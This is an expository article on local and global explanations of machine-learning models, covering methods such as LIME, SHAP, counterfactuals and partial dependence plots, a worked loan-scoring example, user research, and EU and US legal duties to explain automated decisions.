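# Local and global explanations of predictive models: why people need both, why most methods give one, and how tools combine them

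## Explaining one prediction and summarising a whole model

A predictive model is a rule that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a patient has the flu, or what a flat will sell for. Instead of writing the rule by hand, a developer now usually gives a learning algorithm many past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm searches for the rule that fits them best. The facts that go into the model are called features. A lender's model might take income, age and the number of missed payments as features and return a credit score.

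Some of these rules are short enough to read, but others are far too long. A random forest combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and a single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications, so even the developers cannot follow how the input leads to the output. Such models are called black boxes, and the field that tries to explain them is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning.

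Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define "explaining a prediction" as showing a person, in words or pictures, how the parts of a case relate to the model's prediction. In their example, a model predicts flu and the explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can check this list against medical knowledge. But the list describes the model and is not evidence that headaches cause flu. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that mistaking such weights for causal effects is one of the major sources of misreading when the stakes are high.

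The symptom list is a local explanation, which describes why a model gave one particular prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a dataset or its whole input space, for example that fever outweighs every other symptom for most patients. The two differ in scope, which is the set of cases and questions about which an explanation supports conclusions. The symptom list supports a conclusion about one patient, but it doesn't show whether headache would count the same way for the next patient.

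### Scope as a region of inputs

Imagine every possible loan applicant as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, use this picture to put local and global explanation into a single definition. Let f be the black box and A a region of its input space. They assume a family of candidate models that a person could read, a measure L(T, f, A) of how badly a candidate T imitates f on A, and a measure Ω(T) of how complicated T is. T explains f on A if two things hold:

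- its error L(T, f, A) comes within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate reaches on A;
- its complexity Ω(T) stays at or below a ceiling κ.

Global and local explanations differ only in the region A. For a global explanation, A is the part of the input space that matters for the task, such as every applicant the lender might plausibly see. For a local explanation, A is a ball around one case, meaning all inputs within a distance r of it. Fidelity is how closely T matches f inside A.

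The price of a flat may depend on its size in a complicated way over the whole market and still follow a straight line between 90 and 110 square metres. So a very simple T can do well in a small ball and badly outside it. The person building the explanation has to choose the radius r and how to measure distance, and so decides, for example, whether an applicant with one more missed payment is a near neighbour or a distant one.

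The definition also requires only that T come close to the best candidate in the family, which may itself be a poor match for f. If the family contains only straight lines and f bends sharply inside A, the best line qualifies as an explanation even though it is misleading. A reader therefore needs the fidelity figure along with the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since features that matter around one case may not matter overall. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the simple model matches the black box everywhere, but not if it matches only on average. A low average error still allows large errors in a small region of the input space, and one applicant's neighbourhood may lie in that region.

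The idea of a region also helps with the many explanations that are not imitation models. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) studies sets of features that suffice for a decision. Income suffices locally for one loan applicant if other applicants with the same income would probably get the same decision, whatever their age. The global version measures how consistently this holds across all income groups. A feature that suffices for one applicant can score poorly on the global measure when the model relies on interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Regional explanations fall between local and global ones and describe a model's behaviour on a group of similar cases.

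### Three meanings of "global"

Writers use "global" for three different things, and a statement that is true in one sense can be false in another.

The most demanding sense concerns the model's structure, meaning its weights, splits and rules and how they work together. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, requires comprehending the entire model at once and argues that people can hardly ever do it. Nobody can picture a linear model's surface in a space of five features. People instead read the parts separately, which can mislead them. For example, a linear model of house prices may give the number of rooms a negative weight because the model also includes floor area, and at a fixed floor area more rooms means smaller ones.

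In a second sense, "global" refers to a model's behaviour over all possible inputs, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, regardless of what goes on inside the model. *Regional Explanations* (2026) uses the word this way.

The third sense of "global" is average behaviour on one dataset. *Methods Overview*, from the current edition of Molnar's book, defines global methods this way. So does *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which refers to a dataset or a patient population. Its example is ranking the tissue features that a tumour classifier relies on most consistently.

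The second and third senses diverge wherever the data are thin. If a hospital's records contain no children with a certain disease, an average over those records doesn't show how the model would treat such a child. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* points out that some interactions emerge only when one observes a substantial part of the input space, so an explanation fitted to a sparse sample can miss the model's actual logic. Partial dependence plots, importance rankings and most other everyday global tools produce averages over a dataset, but people often read them as statements about the model itself.

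### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

The scope of an explanation is separate from how someone obtains it. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish model-based interpretability, where the developer restricts the model to a form that people can read, from post hoc interpretability, where an analyst extracts information from a trained model. Restricting the model can reduce predictive accuracy, because it rules out models that might fit better. Post hoc analysis leaves the predictions unchanged, but the analyst's description may not match what the model learned.

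One example of a readable model is a list of if-then rules for stroke risk, learned from the records of 12,586 patients. The full list is a global explanation in the structural sense. The first rule gives a risk of 58.9 percent for a patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), and that rule alone is a local explanation of the patient's prediction. Additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, are another readable design.

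So all four combinations of the two distinctions exist, though it is easy to see why people confuse the distinctions. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) has a table with separate columns for scope and method, but it uses the same two tools, SHAP and LIME, as examples of both local and post hoc explanations. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, also from Molnar's earlier edition, lists "local or global?" as a separate question and allows for answers in between.

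### The terms and the basic methods

Both kinds of explanation are older than the terms for them. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trace attempts to imitate an entire black box with a readable model back to Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996. By 2010 at least two groups had published ways to explain individual classifications. In their other 2016 paper, the one with the flu example, Ribeiro and colleagues put "local" in the name of a method. They linked local explanations to trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and global ones to trusting a model enough to deploy it. In 2019 Murdoch and colleagues proposed the terms "prediction-level" and "dataset-level" for the same pair. The term "dataset-level" has the advantage of specifying what the summary covers.

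*Why Should I Trust You?* introduces LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME generates altered copies of the case, such as a text with some words deleted or a photograph with patches greyed out, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g matches the black box f near the case x, πₓ measures closeness to x, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights in g are a local explanation of the prediction for x.

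Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's features. The calculation starts with no features known, so the best guess is the average. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. Because the order can matter, it repeats this for every order and takes the mean for each feature. This mean is the feature's attribution, which measures how much the feature pushed the prediction up or down. The attributions add up exactly to the gap, and they are again local because they explain a single prediction.

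A counterfactual explanation is a local explanation that gives the smallest change to a case that would have changed the outcome. For example, the lender's model would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed one fewer payment. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) consider this form useful for people who have received an unfavourable decision, because it offers them some recourse.

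An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, introduced by Goldstein and colleagues in 2015, shows how a model's prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. A single curve is a local explanation, but plotting the curves for every case in the data starts to give a global one. Carrillo and colleagues list the method under both scopes.

The average of all those curves is a partial dependence plot, which Friedman had published in 2001. It shows the model's average prediction as one feature varies, so it is global in the dataset sense. But if a feature raises the prediction for half of the cases and lowers it for the other half, the plot can be flat. When features are correlated, the average also includes predictions for combinations that hardly occur, such as a seven-room flat of 30 square metres.

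Permutation importance is a global method that measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one feature. An analyst shuffles that feature's values among the cases, so that each applicant receives, for example, another applicant's income, and measures how much the model's error grows. Unlike the methods above, this calculation requires the true outcomes.

A global surrogate applies LIME's basic idea to the whole dataset. The Society of Actuaries article *Surrogate Models*, which uses car insurance pricing as its example, describes training the black box, running it on a new dataset, and then training a readable model to reproduce the black box's predictions. The analyst reads this surrogate in place of the black box. How much it reveals about the black box depends on its fidelity.

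### A loan score worked by hand

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with the formula

Score = 50 + 10a − 20b

where a is 1 for an applicant with steady income and b is 1 for an applicant with a missed payment on file; otherwise each is 0. Half of the applicants have steady income and a quarter have missed a payment. The average score is therefore 50 + 10 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.25 = 50.

For a linear formula with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut to the Shapley values is to multiply each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. They start the sum from the formula's constant when it should start from the average prediction, but here both are 50. Steady income contributes 10 × (1 − 0.5) = +5, and a missed payment contributes −20 × (1 − 0.25) = −15. A clean record contributes only −20 × (0 − 0.25) = +5, because three quarters of applicants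 have one.

| Steady income | Missed payment | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | +5 | −15 |
| yes | no | 60 | +5 | +5 |
| no | yes | 30 | −5 | −15 |
| no | no | 50 | −5 | +5 |

Each row is a local explanation. The first applicant scores 40, ten points below average, and the missed payment accounts for the shortfall.

A common way to get a global ranking from such a table is to average the absolute values in each column over all applicants. Income averages 5, since every applicant has either +5 or −5. Missed payments average 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5 = 7.5, so they rank first globally. But for the applicant who scores 60, the two features tie at +5. A loan officer who told this applicant that missed payments had mattered most would be wrong, because that is true only on average across applicants.

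The ranking depends on the pool of applicants. If only one applicant in twenty had missed a payment, the average attribution to missed payments would fall to 0.05 × 19 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.9, and income would rank first, even though the lender had not changed the formula. The order in the dataset-level summary would change, but someone who already understood the model globally, in the structural sense, would learn nothing new about it.

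The local attributions also depend on a choice of reference point, which here is the average applicant. Comparing the second applicant instead with someone who has neither steady income nor a missed payment changes the attributions to +10 for income and 0 for missed payments, so they are no longer tied. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such choices, including the reference point and what it means for a feature to be "absent". An analyst can fill in an absent feature with values from all applicants, or only from those who resemble this one in the known features. The two procedures are sure to agree only when the features are independent, as the shortcut above assumes.

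The other methods give different information about the same formula. If the lender approves scores of 50 and above, the counterfactual for the first applicant is having no missed payment, which would raise the score to 60. That applicant's ICE curve for missed payments drops from 60 to 40, and the partial dependence plot drops from 55 to 35. Permutation importance also ranks missed payments first, but by a wider margin than the attributions. If the formula initially predicted outcomes perfectly, shuffling income in a large pool would raise the average squared error by 50, and shuffling missed payments would raise it by 150. That ratio is three to one, compared with one and a half to one for the attributions. *Methods Overview* warns that each importance measure has its own definition of importance.

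The formula contains no interactions, so a missed payment takes the same number of points from every applicant, and both curves for missed payments fall by the same 20 points. The local and global rankings still differ. In a model with interactions, the drop would also vary between applicants, and the partial dependence plot would show only the average drop.

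## The argument that people need both kinds of explanation

In the loan example, missed payments mattered most across all applicants, but for the applicant who scored 60 they mattered no more than income did. Someone who knows only one of these facts can easily get the other wrong. The argument for offering both kinds of explanation generalises from cases like this one. It has three premises:

1. People ask some questions about single predictions and others about how a model behaves in general.
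2. An explanation of one kind does not answer questions of the other kind.
3. The same person often has both kinds of question within one task.

If all three premises are true, a tool that offers only one kind of explanation leaves some needs unmet. Without premise 3, the argument shows only that both kinds should exist somewhere, for example in a letter to the applicant and a separate dashboard for the lender's analysts.

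### Who asks which questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what users of their AI products wanted to know. To prompt them, the researchers wrote a question bank, a list of typical questions that existing explanation methods can answer. Five of its nine categories concern a single case: why the model made this prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if the case were different, what change would produce a different prediction, and how far the case could change without altering the prediction. The other four concern the system as a whole: its overall logic, training data, output and performance.

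The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Users of every product asked local questions about why the system had made a particular prediction, especially a surprising one, and the designers often ranked this category first. Global questions about the system's overall logic came mainly from people who checked quality, could change the model or its data, or had a background in AI or analytics. The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance last and mentioned only three questions about changing a case to see what happens.

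This is good evidence that both kinds of question exist, but weaker evidence about how common each one is, because the designers were speaking for their users and all worked for one company. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later presented a design method in which a team starts from its own users' questions, and demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

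The balance between local and global questions also depends on a person's role. The decision subject, the person a prediction is about, has mostly local questions. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for explanation methods, gives the examples of why an outcome occurred and what could change it. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, also assign local explanations to customers and clients, because those people care about decisions that affect them directly. A refused applicant who suspects unfair treatment has a global question when they want to know whether the lender treats other people with the same record the same way. It is unclear how many applicants want to know this, since these assignments rest on reasoning about roles, not interviews with applicants.

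Professionals who use a model need local explanations to decide what to do next. For example, one of the IBM designers worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If bad weather is causing a delay, the manager can do nothing, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. Professionals also need some idea of when the tool tends to fail.

Developers have the clearest need for both kinds of explanation. Calderon and Reichart describe developers using local explanations to debug unusual cases and global ones to improve parts of a model.

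Sources disagree about which explanations auditors need. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) groups auditors with developers as people who mainly need global explanations, while the people who operate a system and those it judges need local ones. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) finds more overlap and describes an auditor who inspects both the whole model and particular cases. This second account seems closer to how auditing works in other fields, such as accounting, where an auditor checks both the totals and a sample of invoices.

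Regulators need to know whether a model harms a group of people, which is a global question. They may also have to investigate a single complaint. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a bank's fraud detector for which regulators require, among other things, the ability to reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked transaction.

### What one kind leaves unanswered

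Suppose a lender uses the formula from the loan example, refuses scores below 50, and approves the same share of women as men. One woman with steady income has never missed a payment, but her file wrongly lists one, so she scores 40 instead of 60 and the lender refuses her. The approval rates still look fair, and the importance ranking still correctly puts missed payments first, so she can't find the mistake from either. But her own attributions include −15 for a missed payment that she knows never happened.

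A model can be accurate on average and still treat many people wrongly. The fraud detector in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which 0.08 percent are fraudulent. It catches 83 percent of the fraud, and 71 percent of the transactions it flags are fraudulent. At those rates, it flags about 1,100 legitimate transactions a day, or roughly one in 3,700. A customer whose card was blocked could not learn why from any of these figures.

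In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a general explanation failed to account for a single result. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the company had arrived at her score, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This describes the method in general terms but doesn't identify what counted against her. The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court also saw clear signs that the information was untrue, but even a true statement about equal weighting would not have explained the refusal.

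The reverse failure occurs when a decision that looks reasonable by itself hides a biased pattern. Suppose b in the loan formula marks a gap in the applicant's employment history instead of a missed payment, with the same penalty of 20 points. Anyone with a gap scores 40 or less and is refused, and everyone else scores at least 50. If 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men have a gap, the lender refuses women three times as often as men. Each refusal letter accurately cites the gap, and the model has no feature for sex. The difference is visible only when many applicants are compared.

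Some global explanations would miss the disparity too. An importance ranking would put employment gaps at the top but wouldn't show that they affect women more often. To see that, the lender would have to compare refusal rates by sex. Premise 2 is correct that a local explanation can't answer a global question, but a particular global explanation may not answer it either.

Premise 2 also has an exception for models short enough to read in full. An applicant who knows the whole loan formula, the cut-off and the facts on her file can work out her own result and see what would change it, so a global explanation in the structural sense answers local questions. The premise holds for averages, rankings and other dataset-level summaries of models that are too large to read. Liao and colleagues note that a decision tree that imitates such a model can answer questions about single predictions but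 may not cover every case.

### Both questions in one task

Premise 3 has less direct evidence than the other two. One designer told Liao and colleagues that once users trust a system, their questions go "from broad to ultra-specific". The interviews also suggest that users tend to ask about training data and output when they start using a system, and about particular predictions in their daily work. Both observations suggest that the same person needs both kinds of explanation over months of using a product, which is not quite the same as needing both within one task.

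A doctor's work shows why local and global explanations can be hard to separate. Suppose a system flags a possible tumour on a scan and highlights the patch of the image that contributed most. How seriously the doctor should take the flag depends on how the system behaves in general. A designer in the IBM study explained that doctors tolerate many false alarms because missing a tumour could be fatal. Designers in the study thought a product should explain such a deliberate trade-off to its users, since it might change what they do. A doctor who knows that the system raises many false alarms can treat an unremarkable highlighted patch as weak evidence, whereas the same patch would be stronger evidence in a system that rarely raises them.

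Loan officers face a similar problem when they can override a model. Suppose a self-employed applicant gets a low score, and the explanation gives irregular income as the reason. The officer can check whether the income is irregular. But to decide whether to override the refusal, the officer also needs to know whether the model tends to underrate self-employed people who go on to repay, which an explanation of one application can't show.

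In the IBM study, both questions came up about the same products in a retail tool. The company wanted to know which product attributes mattered most overall so it could ask the manufacturer to include them in the data. For a single pair of trousers, LIME gave the boot cut as the reason it would not sell. The designer found this unsatisfying because it didn't show whether a skinny cut would have done better.

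Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Explaining Models* a workflow for fairness reviews that relies on premise 3, using global explanations to evaluate the model and local ones to scrutinise individual cases. But nobody in these sources has counted how often professionals ask both kinds of question during one decision. The premise is plausible for people who can override a model or who answer for its results, but less so for someone who receives one decision and never sees the system again.

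### What the law requires

Legal duties to explain a model are mostly duties to the person affected by a decision, and they mostly require local explanations. The main exception is a duty to organisations that buy or use a system.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Scope | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects | the procedure and principles applied to that person's data | both, but mainly local | 2018 |
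| EU AI Act, Article 13 | an organisation using a high-risk system | the system's capabilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | mainly global | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | a person whom a decision affects adversely | the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | mainly local | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, adverse-action notices | an applicant refused credit | the specific principal reasons | local | 1970s |

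CK's case, C-203/22, led to the most detailed ruling on the GDPR provision. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of both the mechanism behind the decision and its result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step. The Court added that for a credit profile it may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a local, counterfactual explanation.

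The ruling therefore mentions both kinds of explanation but requires less global explanation than the word "mechanism" might suggest. The company has to explain how it used CK's data, but the judgment does not require it to show her how the model treats other groups or how often it makes mistakes.

A credit agency can't avoid the duty just because another company makes the final decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) discusses the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, under which a score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold and applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing.

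The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output and use it properly. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that this right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

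Under an amendment made in July 2026, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful how much anyone can do with the right before then. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

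Credit applicants may gain little from Article 86. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* holds that the article does not apply to credit scoring at all. Annex III lists creditworthiness assessments, but Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for many applicants.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or notify the applicant of the right to request them. The official commentary on the rule advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. For the loan applicant who scored 40, the reason would be the missed payment. The law that requires these reasons also prohibits discrimination in lending, but an applicant can't use a list of reasons to check for discrimination, as the example of employment gaps showed.

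### Four objections

A refused loan applicant arguably needs only an explanation of her own case, since she can't change the lender's model. She wants to know what counted against her and what she could do about it, and a good counterfactual covers both. European and American law largely reflects this view. A description of the model's general behaviour would be more to read without helping her decide what to do.

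This is convincing for an applicant who accepts the decision and wants to do better next time. An applicant who wants to contest it may have to show that the lender applied a different rule to her than to others, and an explanation of her own decision can't establish that. In CK's case, the expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed other people's results to check what the company had told her, and proposed a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not give her direct access to such a list. It held that where an explanation would contain trade secrets or other people's data, the company must disclose them to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. So decision subjects sometimes need a global check, but someone else can carry it out for them.

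The opposite objection applies to regulators. Calderon and Reichart write that a regulator might only need to know that a model performs equally well for two groups, which doesn't require knowing the cause of each decision. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) goes further, arguing that determining fairness is not the purpose of explanations, because statistics designed to measure fairness already exist. On this view, the regulator in the employment-gap example should compare refusal rates and doesn't need a local or global explanation.

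Refusal rates are enough to detect the gap between men and women, but they don't show which feature produced it, and the same paper accepts that explanations may help to find out why a classifier is unfair. Some supervisors also work case by case. *SHARC* (2026), which explains a model of a bank's losses under market stress, uses local explanations because, it argues, auditors of bank capital want an account of each calculation and not a summary of average behaviour. This claim rests on the paper's own reading of the rules, not a survey of auditors, but a supervisor who handles complaints would have the same need.

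Aggregate figures can also be too coarse. Some lenders score some applicants with a readable formula and the rest with an opaque model. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points out that two such lenders can report the same overall fairness ratio while one sends many more people from a protected group to the opaque model. Those people are less likely to get a clear reason for their result. A regulator could discover this with a finer statistic, so the example supports explaining how a model treats groups more than explaining every decision.

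The objection to premise 3 is that each group of people can have its own tool. If applicants mostly need local explanations and developers mostly need global ones, two simple tools might serve them better than one complicated tool. Each tool could use its readers' vocabulary, and the lender wouldn't have to show customers anything confidential. The roles in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* are almost distinct enough for this to work.

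The doctor and the loan officer don't fit such a division, because they need a general fact to interpret a particular result. Separate tools can also contradict each other. If a letter to the applicant compares her with the average applicant and the auditor's report uses a different reference point, the two may rank the same features differently, as in the loan example. Someone at the lender will then have to explain the difference, which in CK's case was a legal duty. The Court held that her right covered an explanation of why the company's actual profiling, if it had taken place, gave a different result from the one it had reported to her. Separate tools could still work well if they explained the same model with the same reference point, and if people like the loan officer could use both.

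The last objection is that explanations take up users' attention. A designer of medical software told Liao and colleagues that every opportunity to explain more came "at the cost of the seamless integration", and that doctors cared most about an undisturbed workflow. Other designers worried that explanations would put users off a useful product by exposing reasoning they found oversimplified or outdated. More information can also do harm. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations that didn't suit the reader led to inappropriate reliance on a model, even when their evidence was technically correct.

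These drawbacks are a good reason not to show everything at once, but they don't justify leaving out one kind of explanation as strongly, since a tool can show the reason for the current prediction and keep the general account one click away. The general account can often be short as well. Many of the questions about overall logic that Liao and colleagues collected were only about which features mattered most or whether the system used a certain feature, and one sentence can answer either.

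## Why most methods explain single predictions

Existing methods seem to favor local explanations, even if people need both kinds. Most research on explanation concerns single decisions, according to *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022). Local explanations are the most common kind for deep neural networks, according to *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Neither paper gives a count, and existing counts support a narrower claim.

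### How common local methods are

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations of a working AI model. Of these, 69 used only local explanations, 4 used only global ones and 9 used both. Local explanations therefore dominate in this field, at least in studies with users, which may leave out methods that data scientists use among themselves.

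Carrillo and colleagues list 26 methods for explaining individual predictions, of which 19 are only local and 7 can also give global explanations. They deliberately left out purely global methods, so their list can't be used to estimate what share of all methods is local. Within the list, all 12 methods that depend on a model's internal structure are only local, compared with half of the 14 that work with any model. Of those 12, 11 are for neural networks.

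Part of the reason is technical. Several of these 11 methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly. The procedure that trains a neural network also yields these gradients with little extra computation, but a gradient describes the network only at one input.

The type of data matters too. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) considers local methods particularly suitable for images and text, and global methods for structured data such as a table of loan applicants. The income column means the same thing for every applicant, so its average effect is informative. The average effect of an image's top left pixel is not very informative, because that pixel may show sky in one photograph and a face in the next.

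Organisations don't necessarily use what researchers publish. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations, and none of them reported deploying a global technique. This finding is old, and it is weak evidence because the study deliberately focused on local techniques. It also described global techniques as those that identify learned concepts, simpler models that imitate the original, typical examples or the shape of the data. That description leaves out importance rankings and partial dependence plots, so a company that used them might not have counted as using a global technique.

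The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is newer, and its results differ. Of the 118 firms it covers, 75 percent used AI, and 81 percent of those used some explanation method. The most popular method was feature importance, at 72 percent, which the report describes as a general ranking of features. Shapley values came second, at 64 percent, and over half of the firms used three or more methods.

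The survey didn't ask whether firms were explaining single predictions or whole models, and Shapley values can serve either purpose. The results also reflect financial firms' preference for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, works well on tabular data, and accounted for 32 percent of all uses. Still, a general ranking could hardly have come first if these firms explained only single predictions.

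Global methods are also older than the best-known local ones. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalised additive models in 1986. Friedman's partial dependence plots and Leo Breiman's permutation importance both date from 2001, fifteen years before LIME. In June 2020, according to Carrillo and colleagues, Friedman's paper had 10,353 citations and the LIME paper had 3,236. Friedman's total overstates how often the plots were cited, because his paper also introduced gradient boosting and many of the citations are surely for that.

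So local methods dominate for neural networks and in medical user studies, but they don't clearly dominate for tables of data. A good explanation of why local methods are so common should also account for this difference.

### Accuracy in a small region

Suppose a model predicts f(x) = x² from one feature x between −1 and 1, and an analyst wants to explain it with a straight line. The tangent at x = 0.8 is 1.6x − 0.64, which differs from the model's prediction by exactly (x − 0.8)². Within 0.1 of that point, the difference is at most 0.01.

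Over the whole range, the line with the lowest average squared error is flat at 1/3. Its error is 1/3 in the middle and 2/3 at either end, and a flat line wrongly implies that x has no effect. The line with the smallest maximum error is flat at 1/2, and its error still reaches 1/2.

The tangent is a poor approximation elsewhere. At x = −0.8 it gives −1.92, while the model returns 0.64. It also slopes the wrong way, since the model's prediction falls there as x rises.

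Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a general version of this advantage. The explanations are again imitation models, and Rao measures their size by the length of the shortest computer program that computes them. If all explanations have the same size limit, and each case gets the explanation with the smallest worst error in the surrounding neighbourhood, then on average these local errors can't exceed the worst error of the best global explanation. This is because the best global explanation is also a candidate in every neighbourhood, and its worst error there can't be greater than its worst error overall.

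But the lemma compares a global explanation with a single local one. It takes ten tangents to cover the whole range of x² with an error of at most 0.01, and together they are longer than the formula x². A local explanation is more accurate for its size partly because it covers fewer inputs.

Local methods' advantage in fidelity also depends on which forms of explanation the analyst allows. The function x² has an exact global explanation if parabolas are allowed, and a linear formula such as the loan score already has one. The advantage is therefore greatest when the model curves sharply or has strong interactions and the reader gets only a short list of weights, as with LIME. Such curvature and interactions are more typical of neural networks than of the simpler models that many firms use on tabular data.

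### Access and data

Local methods are convenient because many of them need only one case and the ability to run the model. LIME, for example, can explain how a model classified a text without access to the model's internals or its training data.

Using only a model's inputs and outputs doesn't separate local methods from global ones very well. Carrillo and colleagues point out that all the methods in their model-agnostic group work this way, including partial dependence plots, which are global. To plot the effect of income at 20 values for 1,000 applicants, an analyst runs the model 20,000 times, which takes little time for most models of tabular data.

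The need for data makes a bigger difference. A partial dependence plot requires a representative sample of applicants, and permutation importance also requires their true outcomes. A refused applicant has only their own file, so they can't use global methods. Developers usually have both the sample and the outcomes, and they were the main users of explanations in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, so a lack of data can't explain why they used local methods.

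### Demand from individuals

The legal rights and complaints of people who receive decisions create demand for local explanations. One company told Bhatt and colleagues that it had to give customers reasons for underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the US requirement to give refused borrowers a "reason code" led the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on models that produce clearer reasons.

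Mohammadi and colleagues also argue that companies may supply explanations even when the law doesn't require them. In their mathematical model, two firms compete for customers who differ in how much they value quality and explanations. In some conditions, the firms offer as much explanation without regulation as with it, because explanations make the product more valuable and let them charge more. This result depends on assuming that customers value explanations and that firms can adopt the methods for free, both of which favour explanation.

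Companies rarely showed explanations to customers. Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of local explanations. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. Companies withheld explanations from the people affected because the explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding, some took too long to compute, and some risked revealing private data.

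Demand from individuals may therefore explain why researchers design and justify methods for single predictions, but it explains much less about who uses them. Engineers used them to find out why a model did badly on particular inputs. The interviewees who didn't yet use any explanation tool also had global needs. They wanted to find whole regions of the input space where a model did badly, remove unnecessary features, and learn whether changes in the data after deployment would affect the model's results. One was using 60 features and wondered whether 5 would work as well.

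### What evaluations measure

Researchers have to show that a new method works, and local explanations are easier to test in large numbers. A dataset of 1,000 applicants provides 1,000 predictions to explain but only one global ranking of feature importance. Many tests also suit single predictions. For example, a researcher can check whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value, or whether removing the top feature changes the prediction.

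*XAI-Arena* (2026) illustrates the imbalance. It used large language models to rate explanations from three local methods and two global ones on several qualities. For each quality, it collected 8,172 ratings of the local methods and 1,816 of the global ones. On average, each local method received three times as many ratings as each global method (2,724 versus 908).

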